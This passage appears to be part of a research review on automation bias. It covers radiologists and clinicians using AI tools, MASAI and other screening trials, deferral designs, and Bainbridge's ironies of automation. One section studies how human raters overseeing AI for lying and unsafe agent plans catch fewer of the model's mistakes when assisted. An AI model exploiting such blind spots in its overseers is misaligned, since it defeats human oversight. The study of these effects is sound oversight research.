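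Whether this is a good trade depends on how common aneurysms are. Half the scans in the experiment contained one, but about 2% of people in the general population have one. Kim and colleagues cite a typical sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5% for this kind of software. Among 1,000 people from the general population, it would correctly flag about 18 with an aneurysm and wrongly flag about 162 without one. A reader who finds false marks hard to dismiss would send many healthy people for further tests.

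### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers in their study assumed that a commercial product must have high sensitivity and were not very concerned about misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of AI misses on mammograms, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

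The drop could be a serious problem for screening, since a reader working alone would have caught many of these cancers. Eye tracking also showed that the readers looked at these images slightly less intensively with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is very small compared with the fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at the right place and then decided that an unmarked area was harmless.

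Surprisingly, on healthy women's mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers made fewer false alarms with the marks than without them, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The low suspicion scores displayed with some marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and only two did so with AI.

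Another possible explanation is that the readers were less willing to recall women in the second round, which was always the one with AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI's marks had no effect. Sánchez reports that the readers' gaze changed only when the tool was wrong, which counts against a general shift but doesn't rule it out. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes.

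### Doctors and language models

A written diagnosis can be harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can look again at the marked area, but a doctor who doubts a language model's diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial in the review tested the idea directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases. Both groups had access to a language model's suggestions, but for one group the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though the doctors did not have to consult the model.

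Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But no group worked without the model, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the other doctors, as with the mammograms. The trial also had no group without the AI course, so it shows that trained doctors can still be misled but not whether the training helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI recommendations greatly improved their decisions, but wrong ones made them significantly less accurate than without AI.

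### People who check the behaviour of AI systems

People also judge whether AI systems behave acceptably, for example whether a chatbot is lying or an AI agent's plan is dangerous. If people and AI systems make different mistakes on these tasks, combining their answers could be more accurate than relying on either alone. Two studies from 2026, by overlapping teams, tested this with paid online workers.

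*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions on topics such as deception, unsafe plans, bias and facts, and used the most common answer among three raters for each question. Without assistance, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and the language model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

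The raters also complemented Sonnet better than Gemini, another language model, did, because their mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's. Choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with more than 78% for either model paired with people.

Shi and colleagues then looked at raters who had one of two kinds of AI assistance:

- **Top-N:** The rater saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers were in random order, and the rater did not see how confident the model was.
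- **Iterative subtask delegation:** Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows the raters' accuracy. The figures for questions that the model got right are calculated from the study's other results.

| Condition | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right | All questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
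| No assistance, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Top-N, compared with Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| No assistance, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| Subtask delegation, compared with Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

The last column hides the loss because it combines two opposite changes. Compared with unassisted raters, raters with Top-N correctly answered about 220 fewer of the roughly 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong and about 190 more of the roughly 2,580 that it got right. That is a net loss of only about 30 questions, or 0.8 percentage points. With subtask delegation, the gains were larger than the losses, so overall accuracy rose even though the raters caught far fewer of Gemini's mistakes.

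For oversight, the gains don't make up for the losses, because when the AI's answer is already available, a person can improve on it only by noticing that it is wrong. With Top-N, even always choosing correctly between the raters' answers and Sonnet's would have given the right answer on only about 72% of the questions, down from 78%. The raters also became less accurate on detailed plans for unsafe actions, where a mistake could be dangerous. Their accuracy on these plans fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while it rose on safe plans.

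Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the assistance caused the difference. The model answers used to sort the questions also came from separate runs, so raters may not have seen the same wrong answers. On two of the eight datasets, the assistants had no web search, although the models used for comparison did. One was a set of factual questions on which Top-N raters were 26.3 points less accurate than unassisted raters, and weak assistance may explain part of that gap.

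With Top-N, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong when another answer on the list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right answer on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about emotional understanding. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. They must have found the same wrong answer convincing, perhaps because of its rationale.

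With subtask delegation, the raters had less to do than the design intended. On one dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. The raters there mostly reviewed finished answers.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave raters help from GPT-5-mini on 191 questions for which the model had low confidence. Raters who saw the model's two most likely answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone. Their lead over the AI amounts to less than one of the 122 questions in the test.

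The raters improved mostly on questions where the model's suggestions were right, gaining 17.4 points. On questions where the model was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The raters therefore adopted good suggestions without becoming clearly better or worse at catching mistakes. People got few of these hard questions right to begin with, which left little room for a decline like the one in Shi and colleagues' results.

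### Why choosing between the answers afterwards recovers little

If people and AI systems are right about different questions, a rule could choose between their answers after both have answered. This is called routing. A simple version picks the answer given with more confidence. Another uses the person's answer only when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

Routing recovered almost none of the available gain in either study. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate of the two sources. Xu and colleagues improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

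The rule for choosing between the raters' answer and Sonnet's has to identify the AI's mistakes without knowing the right answer. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of Shi and colleagues' questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Always choosing Sonnet would therefore be correct on 55% of the questions where only one of them was right, and a rule has to beat that to add anything.

Confidence is a weak guide to these cases. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among the raters. Rescaling the confidence scores to match the true success rates did not necessarily help, because it can leave the answers in much the same order. When the AI is confident and wrong, a rule based on its confidence will usually keep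 the mistake.

Assistance can make the problem worse. Raters who used subtask delegation were less likely than unassisted raters to catch Gemini's mistakes, but they were more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the combined answers were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters used Top-N than when they were unassisted. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's can't correct a mistake that the person has adopted from the AI.

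### When people reject right answers

In the same experiments, people often also make mistakes when the AI is right. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues gave the wrong category to about 18% to 20% of the mammograms on which the suggestion was right. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 correctly. If the study's rates apply to these 40, the least experienced radiologists would have corrected about 2 of the 12 wrong suggestions but misrated about 6 of the 28 mammograms with right ones, for a total of about 25 correct. The most experienced would have rated between 28 and 29 correctly, about the same as accepting everything.

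The group that looks most prone to automation bias also made errors by rejecting correct suggestions. An exact match on the BI-RADS scale is a strict standard, and some of these disagreements may have made no difference to the patient. Still, advice to trust the AI less would not obviously have helped these radiologists, who needed to get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

With Top-N, the raters in the oversight study similarly caught only about a fifth of Sonnet's mistakes and gave wrong answers to about 16% of the questions that Sonnet had answered correctly.

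An older trial suggests that people can fail to use very good advice. Sánchez describes how researchers randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through complex written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. The trial did not test these explanations. The chest X-ray experiment in the previous section is clearer evidence of under-reliance, because every radiologist in the AI conditions saw the predictions but gave them too little weight.

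### How much of this is automation bias?

A person who repeats an AI system's mistake may have got the case wrong anyway, so the error doesn't prove that they gave the AI's answer too much weight. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw no AI answer were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong, a gap of about 40 points. With Top-N assistance, the gap was about 63 points. Researchers who tested only the assisted raters might attribute all 63 points to automation bias, although most of the gap was there without assistance.

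The mammograms in Chen's study show the same overlap. Readers working without AI had a specificity of only 21% on the healthy women's images that the tool had wrongly marked, so these images looked suspicious to people as well. Difficulty may matter less in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, because they simulated the AI and its wrong suggestions did not have to fall on the hardest mammograms.

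Deferring to the AI can also be reasonable. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the least experienced radiologists in that study gave median ratings of 9 out of 10 to the AI's accuracy and 2 to their own skill. They had about five months of experience and had just seen the system read 10 mammograms in a row correctly.

A simple calculation shows why a reader who is less accurate than the AI might never overrule it. Suppose the reader answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those. If the reader knows nothing else about the case, deferring to the AI every time produces the fewest errors. The correction rate is then zero, even though the reader has weighed the evidence correctly. A clinic that relies on this review as a safeguard therefore gets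 no protection against the AI's errors.

Expertise helps people catch the AI's mistakes, because a skilled reader has better grounds for disagreeing. With mammograms and aneurysms, the most experienced readers were the best at resisting wrong output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents who judged written breast-imaging cases, also found that more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias, though the sample is too small to show by how much.

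The flight simulator results are the clearest cases of automation bias in the strict sense, because reasonable trust explains them poorly. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so they should have followed the gauges whenever the two disagreed. They also did not perform significantly better at the joystick task than the students without the aid, which suggests that they were not skipping the checks to concentrate on it. The pilots who shut down an engine broke a rule that they endorsed.

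People may have trouble with wrong advice in general, whatever its source. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argue that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes of these errors. For example, two of the radiologists interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that, because of the possible legal consequences, they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm marked by the software even if they doubted it was there. Better training in spotting the software's mistakes would not change that decision, because they would already suspect that the mark was wrong.

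## Does it matter who looks first and who gets which cases?

Order and allocation both matter, because the same radiologist working with the same AI system will miss different cancers depending on whether they see its answer before reading and on which mammograms they are given. Two arrangements have done well in large breast screening studies. In one, the AI replaces one of two radiologists, and in the other, it sorts the mammograms so that most get one reader instead of two. Both reduced human reading by almost half and found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, but no trial has compared them with each other. Deferral, in which the AI leaves some cases to a person, has a weaker record because people decide differently when they know that the AI has withheld an answer.

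### How order and allocation change the errors

A second reader helps only by catching cancers that the first one missed. Of the cancers that the tool left unmarked in the Nottingham study described in the previous section, readers found 71% when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it. If an AI system missed 20 of 100 cancers, then at those rates a radiologist who had not seen its output would find about 14 of the 20, and one who had seen it would find about 8. Together, the radiologist and the AI would miss about 6 cancers if the radiologist had not seen the output and about 12 if the radiologist had, even though both were equally skilled in each case. The rates come from only 14 cancers, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

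Separate reading stops the AI's answer from leading the human into the same mistake, but their errors still partly overlap because some tumours are hard for everyone to see. It also means that the false alarms of both readers add up and somebody has to settle the disagreements.

Triage instead changes how common cancer is among the mammograms a radiologist reads. The Swedish MASAI trial shows how large this change can be. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported its early results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), including the number of cancers found at each level of the AI's risk score. I calculated the last column of the table for a hypothetical finding, such as a faint shadow, that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women.

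| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Chance of cancer if the radiologist sees the shadow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | 9% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | 61% |

A radiologist who recalls the woman with a score of 10 and clears the woman with a score of 3 is reasoning correctly, provided that the shadow adds information beyond the score. But the AI based its score on the same image. If it overlooked a tumour and gave the mammogram a 3, the low score gives the radiologist a reason to dismiss the tumour too. Triage can therefore lead the radiologist to repeat the AI's mistake, even when the image shows no AI marks.

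The low-scoring group also contains more cancer than the table shows, because the table counts only the cancers that radiologists found. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds after an all-clear. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies of the same AI version in which 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so more than half had lower scores. Many would have been invisible at screening, but in other retrospective studies, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

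### The AI as one of two readers

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested AI as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks visible and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers had a record of all three readings, so they could calculate the results for other combinations of readers.

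| Who made the initial readings | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had passed. Replacing a radiologist with the AI therefore paired the remaining radiologist with a reader that missed different cancers. The change also led to 868 more flagged mammograms, but the radiologists in the consensus discussions dismissed so many false alarms that they recalled 73 fewer women.

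In the third row, radiologists still decided on every mammogram that the AI flagged, so the row is closer to a gate-keeper scheme than to AI working alone. Under a gate-keeper scheme, no radiologist would have seen the other 94% of mammograms. The row may also understate how many women such a scheme would recall. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists in the discussion knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to give an all-clear. If the AI were the only initial reader, radiologists would not have that reassurance and might recall more women, both with and without cancer.

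ScreenTrustCAD could compare how many cancers were found but not measure how many all three readers missed, because women whom no reader flagged had no further tests. The British study by Warren and colleagues, published in March 2026, solves part of this problem by using records with 39 months of follow-up. Google developed the AI system, and several Google employees were co-authors. After arbitration, one reader and the AI had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two readers. Both sensitivities are low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared during follow-up, including many that nobody had found at screening.

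The follow-up also shows that much of the benefit of independent reading was lost at arbitration. The records included 371 cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round. The table shows how many of these at least one initial reader flagged and how many were still marked for recall after arbitration, calculated from the published percentages.

| Initial readers | Later cancers flagged before arbitration | Still recalled after arbitration |
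|---|---:|---:|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and the AI | 124 | 31 |

With the AI as second reader, the pair flagged more than twice as many of these cancers, but the arbitrators recalled only a quarter of the women whose cancers were flagged. Some of the decisions not to recall were reasonable, since the AI had often marked the wrong place. When the arbitrators overruled the AI on cancers it had correctly flagged, they also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the women. They said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of these cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. An independent reading is useful only if the person who settles the disagreement can tell when it is right.

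Arbitration also takes time. Replacing the second reader saved 45,602 readings but increased arbitrations by 1,834 (53%). Even if an arbitration takes as long as five readings, the saving is still large. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already reviewed every recall, so the extra work depends on a clinic's existing arbitration rules.

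### Answering before seeing the AI's marks

A clinic with only one reader can keep some of this independence by asking the radiologist to form an answer before looking at the AI's. MASAI used a version of this, in which the software hid its marks at first and the researchers told radiologists to switch them on at the end of each reading. But the radiologists had already seen the risk score in their worklist, so they knew roughly what the AI's assessment was before they opened the image. Every radiologist in the AI group had the same instruction, so the trial can't show whether the order made a difference.

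The main drawback of making radiologists search first is likely to be the extra time. In the reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the average reading time across both radiologists was 21 seconds per mammogram without AI and 13 seconds when they could see its output from the start. If they saved time by searching less carefully, a rule that makes them search first would remove most of the saving. However, the study measured only the time to a yes-or-no decision, and an earlier study it cites found that readings took longer with AI, at 72 seconds compared with 63 without it.

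People may also resist changing an answer once they have given it. That would protect them from wrong advice but make correct advice less useful. This could be a serious drawback for people who already give the AI too little weight, like the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues mention a design that might avoid some of these drawbacks. The AI runs in the background and interrupts only when the radiologist is about to make an obvious mistake, so the radiologist always answers first and rarely has to reconsider. The AI can still interrupt with a confident wrong answer, and it doesn't help with cancers it fails to detect.

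### Triage in the MASAI trial

MASAI provides the strongest evidence on triage because the researchers randomly assigned women to one of two arrangements and followed them for at least two years. The trial included 105,915 women in southwest Sweden. In the AI group, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the AI scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

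Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The last three rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' 2025 report on the same women, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| Outcome | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
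| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers increased by no more than 20% when most mammograms had only one human reader. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result narrowly passed the test, since the upper limit was just below 1.20. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the data are also compatible with a small increase.

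The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have risen to about 78%.

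Finding those cancers early may help the women who have them, or it may lead some of them to have unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Longer follow-up will show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers at later screening rounds.

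Reading fell by 44%, while consensus meetings rose only from 1,958 to 2,023. Letting the AI clear the lowest scores without a human reader would have saved much more reading. In the first 80,000 women, mammograms scored 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group but contained only 6 of the 244 cancers found. A clinic might find that trade-off attractive, but no person would then look at three-quarters of the mammograms.

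MASAI can't show which part of the arrangement produced the benefit, because it tested the sorting together with other changes. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's risk scores and marks, and were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Most of the gain probably came from mammograms scored 10, because they had two human readers, as in the comparison group, plus the AI's information. The researchers never ran the AI on the comparison group's mammograms, so they can't compare the two groups at each score.

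The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not test for synergy. The comparison group's double reading was not strictly independent, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. This may have made the two radiologists more likely to share mistakes. A programme whose radiologists read separately might gain less from switching to triage.

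The radiologists did not simply follow the AI. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled only 189 (39%) of the 490 with scores in the top 1%, despite the instruction, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Lång and colleagues see the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate doesn't include tumours that radiologists miss because the AI gave a low score. The interval cancer result is more reassuring about such misses, but it isn't broken down by score.

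These habits could change as radiologists get used to the system. The increase in cancers found was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or come to trust it more, but chance could also explain a difference of that size. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance later.

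Results from routine screening are broadly consistent with the trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that with AI, cancers found in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations, while the reading workload fell by about a third. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it, and the recall rate barely changed. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the clinics could explain some of the gains.

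### What readers do when cancer is common

The MASAI researchers hoped the risk score would create a "beneficial bias" by making radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more willing to recall women with high scores. The reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggests that such a shift can be large, even when nobody tells the readers how common cancer is.

Half of the women in that study had cancer. After consensus discussion, the original screening radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. The study radiologists, reading the same images without AI, recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy ones. The study radiologists were different people and had less information, so cancer prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

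With AI, the study radiologists had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 86%, which brought them back towards ordinary screening. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in a normal screening population. When the AI disagreed with a study radiologist, it had therefore usually not flagged something that the radiologist had. The radiologists withdrew 168 alarms and added only 6.

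The radiologists had been only weakly suspicious of almost all of these alarms they withdrew, rating 161 of the 168 at 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. They rarely gave up a finding they had rated 4 or 5. They were also more likely to be led to dismiss a real cancer when its signs were subtle, such as a distortion in the tissue, than when they had seen tiny calcium deposits.

This creates a problem for schemes that combine triage with AI advice. A high-risk list is partly meant to make radiologists more alert to faint signs of cancer. If the software also shows them a yes-or-no answer based on a threshold for the general population, they will shift back towards the caution that suits ordinary screening. A clinic can avoid this by lowering the threshold for the high-risk list or by showing the risk score instead, as MASAI did.

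Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift from automation bias that simply adds mistakes. A shift in the threshold reduces either missed cancers or false alarms but increases the other, and the right balance depends on how common cancer is among the cases. With AI, their readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, while false alarms fell by 71. That might be acceptable in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, but it would be a poor trade in a set of cases where half the women do.

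### When the AI withholds its answer

Deferral is meant to protect people from the AI's mistakes by hiding the answers most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read written cases, based on real records, of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and each condition called for a different treatment.

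Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's prediction for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that the researchers replaced the wrong ones with a message saying the model deferred to the clinician. They could identify the wrong predictions because they already knew the diagnoses. They also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to make the system slightly less perfect.

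The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and miss more needed ones. Deferral, which withheld those predictions, brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. Compared with no AI, deferral produced a statistically significant 11-point increase in missed treatments, while the 7-point difference in overall accuracy was not significant. For these patients, missed treatment may be the more harmful error.

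Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did give an answer. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia can attribute the patient's symptoms to heart failure and may not look hard for another cause. The experiment did not test either explanation directly.

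The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change in approach during the survey could have contributed. A general reluctance to treat is an unlikely explanation because it should also have reduced unneeded treatments. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, which suggests the message affected how they saw the patient.

Experience may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The problem may also be smaller when there is only one question to answer. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task in which people saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing. In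 that experiment, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong answers.

### Why simulated teams can look too good

Researchers usually evaluate deferral without observing people using it. They collect answers from people and from the AI separately, then calculate how accurate the two would be together if the AI answered some cases and people answered the rest. This assumes that people decide deferred cases exactly as they would without the AI.

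Under that assumption, accuracy in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would have been 62% when predictions were withheld, 12 points higher than when they were shown. The actual gain was 5 points. The rise in untreated patients would also have been unexpected. A real system would do worse than the one in the experiment, because its wrong answers can't be identified in advance and its confidence is a poor guide to them, as the previous section described.

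An error of this size can reverse a decision about which arrangement to use. Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of 700 easy cases and 75% of 300 hard ones, and a person working without AI is right on 80% of the hard ones. A simulation would predict 95 errors if the AI deferred to the person on the hard cases and 110 if it answered everything. But if deferral lowered the person's accuracy by 7 percentage points, there would be 116 errors, and using the AI alone would be better.

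The same assumption underlies the German simulation of deferral in breast screening and the calculation that favoured splitting chest X-rays between radiologists and AI. Both may be too optimistic, but the direction of the error is hard to predict. In mammography, a list of deferred cases would contain more cancer than usual, and the results from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that radiologists would respond by flagging more cases. A simulation based on readings from ordinary screening would then underestimate how many cancers they find and how many healthy women they recall.

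Warren and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking people to arbitrate the disagreements afresh, although the initial human readings still came from old records. MASAI avoided it altogether because its radiologists knew how the AI had sorted the mammograms when they made real decisions about them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that these effects may be impossible to estimate in advance. They recommend that clinics introducing AI monitor how each radiologist's decisions change, as well as the programme's overall results.

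## Can a person supervise a system that runs by itself?

People can supervise an automatic system fairly well if it warns them that it is failing and leaves them time to act. They are poor at noticing rare failures that come without a warning, and they may lose the skills they need to take over. There is little evidence that cars which steer themselves under a driver's supervision crash less often than ordinary cars. Driverless cars do appear to crash less often than cars driven by people, although the comparison involves different vehicles, roads and drivers.

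### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervision is harder than it looks. It mainly covers industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them with an arbitrary collection of tasks that are too difficult to automate. The operator loses the easy parts of the job and also has to deal with the designer's mistakes.

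Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of watching a screen, they may overshoot and send it swinging back and forth, as a novice does. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they are out of practice.

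The operator also has to know what the process is currently doing. In plants under manual control, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge argues that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for faults for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Alarms therefore have to detect the faults, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

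Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions, because the computer makes them faster and considers more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to rely on human judgement to catch the computer's mistakes. People who supervise software agents face a similar problem, which the next section covers.

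Many operators in 1983 had learned their skills by running plants manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. Operators get less practice when an automatic system rarely fails, so the most successful systems may require the most spending on training.

Simulators can provide some of this practice, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge suggests teaching general problem-solving strategies and, where possible, letting operators control the process by hand briefly during every shift.

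### Why rare failures are hard to notice

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch. A fully attentive supervisor can still misjudge a warning sign, because long experience with a reliable system has taught them not to expect a failure.

Some of this is sound reasoning. Suppose a supervisor sees an odd reading that is 100 times as likely during a failure as during normal operation. The table shows the probability that the system is failing.

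| How often the system is failing when the supervisor checks | Chance that the odd reading means a failure |
|---:|---:|
| 1 check in 100 | 50% |
| 1 check in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 1% |

A supervisor should respond immediately to the reading in the first row, but the same reading in the last row is almost certainly a false alarm. Radiologists face the same problem when they see a faint shadow on the mammogram of a patient from a low-risk group. A supervisor of a very reliable system has to investigate many false alarms to catch one real failure, and few people will keep doing that for years.

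Automatic control can also hide a fault. Bainbridge describes systems that compensate for a developing problem, so the readings look normal until the problem is too large to control. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously rather than gradually. She advises against deliberately making the computer fail more often to give operators more to notice, because they would stop trusting the system.

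A more reliable system can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of the failures. Suppose an old system fails 100 times in a million hours and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, which leaves 20. A new system fails only 10 times in the same period, but its supervisor catches 10%, which leaves 9. The new system is safer, but a company that assumed its supervisors would still catch 80% would expect only 2 uncaught failures.

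### Does more automation make failures worse?

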